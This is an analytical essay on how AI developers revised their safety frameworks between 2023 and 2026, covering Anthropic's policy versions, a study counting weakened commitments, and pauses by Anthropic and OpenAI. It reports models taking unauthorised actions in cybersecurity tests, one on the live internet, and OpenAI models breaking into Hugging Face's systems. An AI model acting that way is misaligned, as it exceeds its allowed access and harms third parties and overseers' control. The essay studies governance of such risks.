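Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal in its public roadmap merely because the company can't meet it. On 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, it announced that it had met two of its goals by launching its ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on whether changing how long it keeps data could improve its safeguards. Both were early steps, so they don't show whether public goals can get a company to complete work as difficult as the jailbreak filters.

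### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Two of the revisions changed the threshold for dramatically faster research, which determines which models count as highly capable. The remaining promises of delay apply only to those models, as does the requirement that an outside reviewer comment publicly when Anthropic redacts important parts of a Risk Report.

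In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers weren't sure whether this meant doubling progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, which might produce a smaller gain. In version 3.1 (2 April 2026), Anthropic chose the more demanding meaning, that progress had to be twice what it would expect without significant help from AI. It also added that models would reach the threshold if they could replace its entire research staff at a cost within a factor of five.

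Version 3.4, from 8 July, made the threshold stricter again by also requiring progress to be twice the fastest sustained pace that Anthropic had seen before AI contributed significantly. Suppose that models had been improving ninefold a year on some scale, but that other sources of progress then began to run out. The next year would bring a threefold improvement without AI's help and a ninefold improvement with it. That is two years' progress in one (3 × 3 = 9), so it could meet the threshold in version 3.1. It would not meet the threshold in version 3.4, because the overall pace would still be ninefold a year. Doubling that pace would take an 81-fold improvement in one year (9 × 9 = 81).

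Anthropic said that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress doesn't indicate this. That is a reasonable way to define the danger, but a company could now hand most of its research to AI and still be below the threshold, as long as its overall progress didn't speed up.

Anthropic disclosed four months later that it had met the threshold even under the stricter wording.

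The other changes tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. In version 3.2, from 29 April, Anthropic allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. In version 3.3, from 26 May, it rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help a team of experts cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now the model would have to be able to stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. It isn't clear whether the higher bar for ability or the lower bar for harm matters more.

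In version 3.4, Anthropic also stopped promising to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, on the grounds that the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. At the same time, it agreed to disclose every redaction in the public versions. By then, the policy also included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where it had not promised to pause.

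### The delays of 2026

Anthropic did pause some work that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. In one test, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took such actions on the live internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and had not resumed some of it by September. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

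OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed this pause and Anthropic's, but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed predictable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Both companies paused because something had gone wrong, without waiting for a capability threshold.

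In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI models to be improved more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. AI's rapid progress since the summer had helped convince Amodei of this. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic immediately committed to the first proposal, as Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

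In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He explained that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

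Some news reports mixed up the six-week delay with other steps. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research would be an experiment, covering each model that advances the frontier.

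It is hard to tell how much these steps hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. That is a sacrifice for a company in a race. But Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to do much damage.

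Some commenters on StanislavKrym's post suggested reasons why the delay might not have set Anthropic back much. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a sham pause would be egregious and that someone would expose it. A third pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, which would have reduced what Anthropic lost by waiting. The delay may also achieve little, since other research continues and Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a few days.

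No rule obliged Anthropic to pause, so if it lost something significant by pausing, that is evidence against the view that a developer left to its own discretion will always continue. But a present-biased developer would also go through with a pause when the losses were small and abandon it when they were large. Six weeks is short compared with what the old policy might have required. Karnofsky thought that reaching the next level of security could mean pausing for years. The old policy, which Anthropic replaced in February, would have required safeguards stronger than ASL-3 for models that dramatically accelerated AI progress. By November, the company had disclosed that it had met a similar threshold.

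Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company will therefore decide for itself when to resume, under the same competitive pressure as before. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the first RSP, under which the company would have paused if it lacked adequate safeguards for a particular model, even if it was sure it could build them eventually.

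Yet Amodei would like governments to adopt something close to the rule Anthropic gave up. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research, but is more enthusiastic about blocking training and release until developers have matching safeguards, because this would reward them for making their models safer. Unlike the old RSP, such a law would bind Anthropic's American rivals too.

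### Thresholds and changes, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made several of its policy changes around the time it neared a threshold. Fifty-two days before it activated ASL-3, it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests, and 8 days before, it narrowed the security standard. Fourteen days after admitting that AI R&D-4 was becoming hard to rule out, it removed its general promise to pause. But that admission can't have started the policy rewrite, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it for a year.

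| Date | Threshold or danger in view | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | ASL-3 and above still ahead | Version 1.0: promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, and to define each level's tests in advance |
| 15 October 2024 | ASL-3 still ahead | Version 2.0: kept the promise to pause, relaxed the testing rules, took on the burden of proof |
| 31 March 2025 | First ASL-3 release 52 days away | Version 2.1: added thresholds, dropped the promise to define the next level's tests |
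| 14 May 2025 | First ASL-3 release 8 days away | Version 2.2: exempted more insiders from the security standard |
| 22 May 2025 | Biological weapons threshold hard to rule out | Activated ASL-3 without proof that the model had crossed the threshold |
| 10 February 2026 | AI R&D-4 hard to rule out | Published a report on sabotage risk |
| 24 February 2026 | AI R&D-4 hard to rule out | Version 3.0: removed AI R&D-4 and the general promise to pause, added Risk Reports and a roadmap |
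| 2 April 2026 | Dramatic acceleration of AI research | Version 3.1: chose the more demanding definition, stated its freedom to pause |
| 29 April 2026 | None in particular | Version 3.2: gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside review |
| 26 May 2026 | New chemical and biological weapons | Version 3.3: raised the bar for ability, lowered it for harm |
| 8 July 2026 | Dramatic acceleration of AI research | Version 3.4: made the threshold harder to reach, agreed to disclose every redaction |
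| Summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by its models | Paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| 10 November 2026 | Dramatic acceleration of AI research | Disclosed that it had met the threshold |
| 30 November 2026 | Next generation of models | Announced the pretraining delay, the pause in general release and the 14-day wait |

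## Whether revisions across the industry run in one direction

Anthropic has revised its framework more often than any other developer, so its record may not be typical. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from across the industry. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, but developers also added many new commitments.

### How Zhu counted changes

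Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Five, including Amazon and NVIDIA, had never issued a second version. The other seven had made nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of them commitment by commitment. The main count leaves out Google DeepMind's first revision and six of Anthropic's. Anthropic had published most of those six with every edit marked.

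A commitment here means any statement that the company will follow some practice, whether worded as firmly as "must" or as softly as "may". Zhu compared each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one to see whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions.

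A change in wording counted as material only if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how firm it was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improving its framework every six months and now promises to do so every twelve, which counts as one weakening.

The result was 710 entries, including 173 additions and 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of those changes, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Of all the commitments in the older versions, about 43% became weaker or disappeared from the framework, 14% became stronger, and the rest stayed materially the same.

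| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Changes the developer's own account did not fully identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
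| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, between two drafts (February 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account |
| xAI (August 2025) | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| xAI (December 2025) | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| xAI (June 2026) | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |

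Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the twelve revisions. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings, partly because its framework contained about 70 commitments while the others had between 17 and 49. Without Anthropic's revisions, the share of weakenings falls to 67%.

### OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's revision was among the most one-sided. In the first version, the company committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it will work with outside testers if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and if such testing is available and feasible. A new footnote adds that a model adapted from one below the threshold for "High" capability will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

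Yet OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the most dangerous level, the new version requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the company also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level, so the rule might change before it ever applied.

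Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework removed the only number from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions.

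Suppose progress is now 2.2 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024. Under the old wording, an outsider could have argued that DeepMind had reached its threshold. Under the new wording, DeepMind can answer that this isn't a substantial acceleration, and outsiders have no figure to check that against. DeepMind could also decide that 1.5 times is enough, so removing the number makes the threshold vaguer but not necessarily higher. Version 3.0's removal of the words "can or" clearly does raise the threshold, because a model that could speed up research doesn't reach it until somebody has used it that way.

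Google DeepMind's next revision went in the other direction. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds thresholds for harm that is significant but not yet severe, and recommends better security against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff, calls the new version a meaningful improvement but points out that it doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

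Meta strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57, over twice as many as in any other revision Zhu traced. But one of the commitments it weakened concerned the central decision in its framework. For models with "high" risk, Meta changed its measure from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This change may be smaller than it sounds, because Meta was already supposed to reduce the risk of such models to a moderate level under the old version, and under the new one it can't release them externally without strong evidence that the safeguards have done so.

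### Longer frameworks with looser promises

The 75% figure includes removed commitments as weakenings but leaves out added ones. If additions were counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up only 48% of all changes.

Counting every new commitment as a stricter one would be too generous, since a new commitment can be as soft as a promise to consider something. Meta accounts for a third of the additions, and Zhu warns that Naver's nine additions are an overcount because the only public record of its first version is a summary.

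A fairer comparison sets removals against additions, and weakenings against strengthenings. Zhu provides this breakdown for the eight revisions that developers explained publicly. In those revisions, developers removed 31 commitments, relocated 8, and added 151. Among the commitments they changed but kept, they weakened 148 and strengthened 54. The frameworks therefore grew longer, while many of their existing commitments became weaker.

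How mixed changes are counted makes less difference. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a revision made it stricter in one way and looser in another. Without these 54 mixed changes, weakenings would make up 70% of the changes to existing commitments. If all 54 were counted as strengthenings, the figure would be about 58%.

A bigger problem is that the count weights every commitment equally, so Microsoft's less frequent discussions matter as much as a change to what a company does with a dangerous model. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the old "Critical" threshold, which covered content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of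 dollars in damage, and said it would handle the problem through its usage policies. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. Counting commitments can't resolve disagreement about how much the change weakened OpenAI's framework, because that depends on how dangerous readers think persuasion is.

### Changes that developers did not announce

Zhu also checked whether a developer's own account of a revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, was enough for a reader to learn what had changed. Microsoft listed "adjusting the update cadence", from which readers could learn that the schedule had changed but not that the discussions would be half as frequent. Under Zhu's strict test, this change counted as unidentified. The lenient test requires only that the account mention the relevant commitment or the group it belongs to.

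The eight revisions with an account contain 392 material changes, including additions. Developers fully identified 36% of them, partly identified 34%, and didn't mention 30%. The unidentified share is therefore 64% under the strict test, which counts partly identified changes as unidentified, and 30% under the lenient one, which doesn't. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, these shares fell to 49% and 20%.

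Developers described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Under the strict test, they did not identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient test, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely. But they more often mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment without making clear that they had weakened it.

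The gap between 70% and 52% is also less certain than the overall direction of the changes. It is based on only 54 strengthenings, two of them OpenAI's. Zhu calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but the test treats each change as independent. They probably aren't independent, because changes in the same revision usually share authors and an announcement. Still, the gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. In DeepMind's version 3.1, the company's account fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

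Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a published file without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but two changes by Meta in early 2025 were material. One deleted "match or" from the description of which models the framework covers, so a model that only equalled the best existing ones was no longer covered.

Unannounced changes make a ratchet harder to notice. An auditor who has only the current version will treat each loosened rule as the baseline when checking the company. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a framework, but not to list each change. Since the law took effect in January 2026, readers have been unable to fully identify 67% of changes, compared with 60% before, though this compares only five revisions with three. Zhu proposes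 that the law require a list of every material change and its direction.

### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model first coded all 710 entries. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually, accepted the rest after spot-checking 45, and later re-examined 249 whose codes had differed in repeat runs. No second person coded the texts independently. Zhu also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements.

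To test the coding, Zhu had two other Claude models code a sample of 50 entries. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, each scored 0.92 against Zhu's codes on what had happened to a commitment. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

The findings were consistent with this. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%, while the share of unidentified changes under the lenient test fell from 53% to 30%. The evidence that existing commitments weakened is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many changes developers failed to mention. But the models all came from one company and followed the same rules, so they could also have misjudged the direction of changes in the same way.

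*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the research organisation SaferAI, provides some evidence from human scorers. Two researchers scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and two others reviewed the scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best available practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unattainable criteria can't be the only reason for the low scores.

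These scores measure how much a framework contains at one moment, so they can't by themselves show a trend. But xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, and both lost marks. xAI had promised in February 2025 to have outside experts test its safeguards. In August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. DeepMind lost marks for making its thresholds vaguer and for replacing the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

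This supports the direction Zhu found in two of the twelve revisions. The support isn't wholly independent, because Zhu used some of SaferAI's examples to calibrate the coding. SaferAI's comparison also lists only changes that lowered a score, although DeepMind's version 3.0 added a new threshold for harmful manipulation.

### From wording to conduct

A developer has to loosen its rules more than once to create a ratchet, and Zhu traced more than one revision for only three companies. Anthropic mostly weakened its existing commitments both times. xAI also mostly weakened its commitments in August 2025, then made four small changes in December, three of which strengthened them. The following June it weakened 24 commitments, including its only numerical limit on dishonesty, which required a model to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI replaced that limit with a general statement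 that it would judge whether risks were acceptable.

DeepMind is the counterexample, since it weakened its framework and then strengthened it. But version 3.1 did not restore the "2x" or the names of the three councils from version 2.0. Someone who compares it only with version 3.0 will see an improvement and may miss these omissions. A framework can therefore get stricter overall while some of its parts stay weakened.

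Companies have mostly loosened the wording of their existing promises, and Anthropic and xAI have done so more than once. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have each made only one such revision, so it is too early to say whether their next ones will start from the looser standard and loosen it further.

Developers can do more than their frameworks require or less than they promise, so looser wording doesn't prove that a company has become less careful. Nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although the company's framework said it would share them. SaferAI notes that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that publishes a lot.

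Anthropic and OpenAI have also each published a separate framework to meet their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models it has released and, in some cases, those it uses internally. A company could loosen its main framework and still have to follow stricter rules in the legal one. Anthropic lists the changes to its legal framework, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

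A ratchet in conduct would mean that developers now accept weaker safeguards for the same dangerous ability than they once did. The closest example here is xAI, whose February 2025 draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published its final framework without those thresholds. xAI broke no formally adopted rule, because the February document was only a draft.

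## Whether the revisions reflect temptation, learning or competition

A developer might loosen a commitment because it is tempted to continue, because it has learned that the commitment was a poor one, or because it can't afford to stop while its rivals carry on. The edit to the safety framework looks the same in each case, but the three explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Temptation | Learning | Competition |
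|---|---|---|---|
| News: did the developer know its reasons when it made the promise? | Yes | No | Not if it had taken its rivals into account |
| Direction: do its changes loosen or tighten? | Loosen | Either | Loosen if rivals are free to continue, tighten if they aren't |
| Timing: when does it make them? | Just before the commitment binds | When evidence arrives | When the race gets closer |
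| Rivals: do its changes follow their moves? | No | Only if it learns from them | Yes |

The four tests can't distinguish temptation from insincerity, because a developer that never meant to pause would get much the same results on all of them as a tempted one.

### Whether the reasons were new

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and gave competition as the main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore acting on a long-standing worry about what rivals would do.

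On 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its first policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It also said that AI able to automate AI research might need safeguards "very far from what can be achieved today", and that researchers might not find tests that caught real dangers without constant false alarms. The last two points resemble Anthropic's other reasons in 2026, which were that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone and that the evidence about risk was ambiguous. But METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if the safeguards were out of reach.

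Still, a developer can learn something important about a possibility it had already considered. Suppose it thought in 2023 that governments had a 60% chance of binding its rivals before models became dangerous, and by 2026 put the chance at 10%. It knew from the start that governments might fail, but it has since learned that failure is much more likely than it had thought.

Karnofsky writes that the weak prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update" and didn't prompt the change. His colleague Hubinger, however, says they are why Anthropic has switched to an approach based on transparency. He thinks the original policies depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely.

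The dates may partly reconcile them. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the federal order on AI safety testing. The bad news about regulation could have been recent when he started, even if it was old by the time Anthropic published the result. In that case, it would be new information relative to the 2023 promise. But Anthropic reissued its policy in March and May 2025 with the promise to pause still in it, while Karnofsky, one of its main advisers on the policy, was already arguing for a change. A large company can take a year to decide, but the promise was already in doubt for anyone who relied on the May version.

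Karnofsky says the rewrite was "first and foremost" about design flaws. Anthropic could have found some of these only by using the policy. For example, staff disagreed about which thieves the security rules had to stop. He also says he hadn't expected people to treat the policies as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise. If he had, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version.

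Other flaws were easier to foresee. Any company that judges for itself whether a burdensome rule applies has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Karnofsky also recalls believing in 2023 that companies couldn't protect model weights from state-backed hackers if powerful AI came very soon. He still thought it was worth agreeing that such protection was desirable, and that companies would eventually "figure something out" if AI came soon without regulation. By his account, then, nobody had settled what to do in roughly the situation that arrived, though readers of the published promise could reasonably think otherwise. Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* described companies committing to stop at a given capability and resume only when they met their safety targets.

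The commenter aysja similarly objected that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. aysja seems right about how large the change was. Learning that a target is unreachable is a good reason to change it, but doesn't by itself show that a developer should continue after missing it. To justify continuing, Karnofsky also needs his other claim, that pausing alone would do little good.

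Outsiders can apply the news test only where a developer gives reasons. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promise to pause, but Zhu found that it never mentioned dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

### Whether honest learning can loosen a policy

A rational learner can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some safeguard is necessary, and plans an experiment. The experiment has a 40% chance of raising the figure to 80% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 30%. On average, the figure stays where it was:

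$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.5$

If a developer expects an experiment to lower its estimate on average, it should lower the estimate immediately. So if outsiders can predict that a developer will come to think its safeguards are less necessary, something besides evidence is probably influencing it.

But an honest learner's policy, unlike its beliefs, can loosen predictably. Suppose the developer requires any safeguard with at least a 20% chance of being necessary, since leaving out a necessary one could be disastrous. It starts with ten safeguards, each with a 50% chance of being necessary. Later evidence raises five of them to 95% and lowers the other five to 5%. The average is still 50%, but the developer drops five safeguards and tightens none. It will also add any safeguards that it first left out because they had only a 10% chance, but that turn out to be necessary.

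An unbiased developer could therefore produce the pattern Zhu found, in which existing commitments mostly weaken while new ones appear. This pattern would also fit Karnofsky's view that the first versions were too ambitious.

This explanation predicts that the loosening should fade, because the first revision should remove most of the excess. At Google DeepMind, weakenings fell from 71% of the changes to existing commitments in one revision to 38% in the next. But they rose at Anthropic, from 82% in October 2024 to 93% in February 2026, and at xAI, from 63% in August 2025 to 71% in June 2026. These increases don't prove bias, because a developer can learn something new between revisions. Still, Anthropic's second large loosening is hard to attribute to the optimism of its first version, because the company had already spent a year correcting that optimism.

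A developer that expects mostly to loosen its policy could also say so when publishing it. By calling its policy a living document, Anthropic told readers to expect changes, but not whether those changes would loosen or tighten it.

### Changes made just before a commitment binds

The revision that looks most like temptation came in May 2025, when Anthropic changed a footnote and loosened security rules that it activated eight days later. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 611 days between the policy's first version and that activation. If it had chosen the dates at random, the chance of at least one revision falling in the last eight days would have been about 4%.

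The timing of the revisions is probably not a coincidence, but temptation need not be the cause. Companies read their rules most carefully when they are about to comply with them, so they are most likely to find mistakes then. The timing test separates learning from temptation well only when the evidence comes from outside that review, such as from a laboratory trial with its own schedule.

Temptation explains the end of Anthropic's promise to pause less well than the date suggests. A present-biased developer should still like the idea of pausing when the pause is far away, but Anthropic dropped the promise when a pause might still have been some way off. Karnofsky chose not to wait until the rule was about to bind, though he thought that could happen fairly soon. Present bias doesn't explain acting in advance to avoid a future cost. However, a developer that never wanted to pause might have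 done the same.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. The next level was "high". OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, a reason that didn't depend on any new test result. The timing and the lack of new information both fit temptation, but OpenAI was also reorganising the whole framework, and in the same revision it began to examine whether models could replicate themselves or hide their abilities.

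OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence against temptation. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development at "Critical" capability, and it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But on 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Between those dates, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

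OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several burdensome restrictions the company placed on its own work. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also kept many Astra projects paused until they met a stricter security standard. Its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. A tempted developer could have loosened the rule during the previous sixteen months, or ignored it.

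It is hard to know how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and the company gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. Some restrictions came directly from the threshold, though. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached it, the company began to monitor every use of the model with tools, not only use during training and testing.

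OpenAI also didn't stop all work on Astra. Training and tests that met the new standard continued. It could argue that the framework allowed this, because the halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and by 18 August it had defined stricter ones. A promise to halt until the company writes a standard is much easier to keep than one to halt until it proves the standard works. But another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

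### Pausing as a game

Competition can make a developer abandon a pause even if its preferences never change. The table gives invented payoffs for a cautious developer and one rival, with the cautious developer's payoff first:

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Unworried rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 1 |
| Only the cautious developer pauses | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
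| Only the rival pauses | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both continue | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. But both would rather pause together than race, so both would gain from an enforceable agreement to pause.

In the assurance game, each company wants to pause if the other will. If the cautious developer thinks the rival will pause with probability $q$, it should pause when

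$4q > 3q + (1 - q)$

which means when $q$ is above one half. A fall in $q$ from 60% to 30%, perhaps because regulation now looks unlikely, would be enough to make it continue.

The unworried rival doesn't believe in the danger. It continues whatever happens, and prefers a race, worth 2, to a joint pause, worth 1. The cautious developer has the same payoffs as in the assurance game and still prefers a joint pause. But it knows the rival will continue, so it gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. If it promised to pause anyway, nobody who knew the payoffs should believe it. This isn't dynamic inconsistency, because at every stage the developer would pause if its rival did and continue if its rival didn't.

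Karnofsky denies that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a pause, so this alone doesn't show that the race is a different game. His claim makes more sense if he means that these companies don't want a joint pause either, as in the last column of the table. In that case a voluntary agreement can't help, because they would refuse to sign it. This would also explain why he doesn't think policies like Anthropic's should aim mainly at better coordination.

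One objection is that developers can influence the payoffs. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that Anthropic could help create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky accepts that the situation could change, and says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits assumes something closer to the assurance game. If OpenAI is sincere, at least one of Anthropic's strongest rivals is worried about the risks, although a single unworried company near the front could still spoil an agreement.

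The game also treats a pause as all or nothing. A company that is three months ahead can stop for two weeks without losing its lead, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic could both pause briefly in 2026 even though neither would promise to stop for years.

### Whether changes follow rivals

If competition drives the revisions, they should follow rivals' moves. Anthropic said the situation hadn't yet arisen, which suggests that no particular move prompted its rewrite. Other developers didn't rush to copy it either. Among the four that revised their frameworks between April and July 2026, weakenings made up 58% of the changes to existing commitments, compared with 75% across all the revisions Zhu traced.

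Even when one company's change follows a rival's, competition may not be the cause. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. It also said that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which risks to track. Those criteria excluded persuasion. Companies can copy both stricter practices and looser definitions because they read one another's documents.

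### Clauses about rivals

A clause in METR's 2023 proposal let a developer scale past its own limits because of rivals, but only under demanding conditions. The developer had to believe that others' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and to have exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive campaigning for regulation. While it continued, it had to keep working with governments to limit scaling by all developers, including itself. It also had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

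In 2024, Karnofsky suggested a much simpler clause that would let a developer stop keeping its commitments if a company that didn't share them was close to building more capable models. The clause left out the campaigning and the public admission, though he referred readers to METR's fuller wording. He says Anthropic's policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Habryka replies that Anthropic could have made the promise itself conditional, and that the employees he spoke to never described it as conditional.

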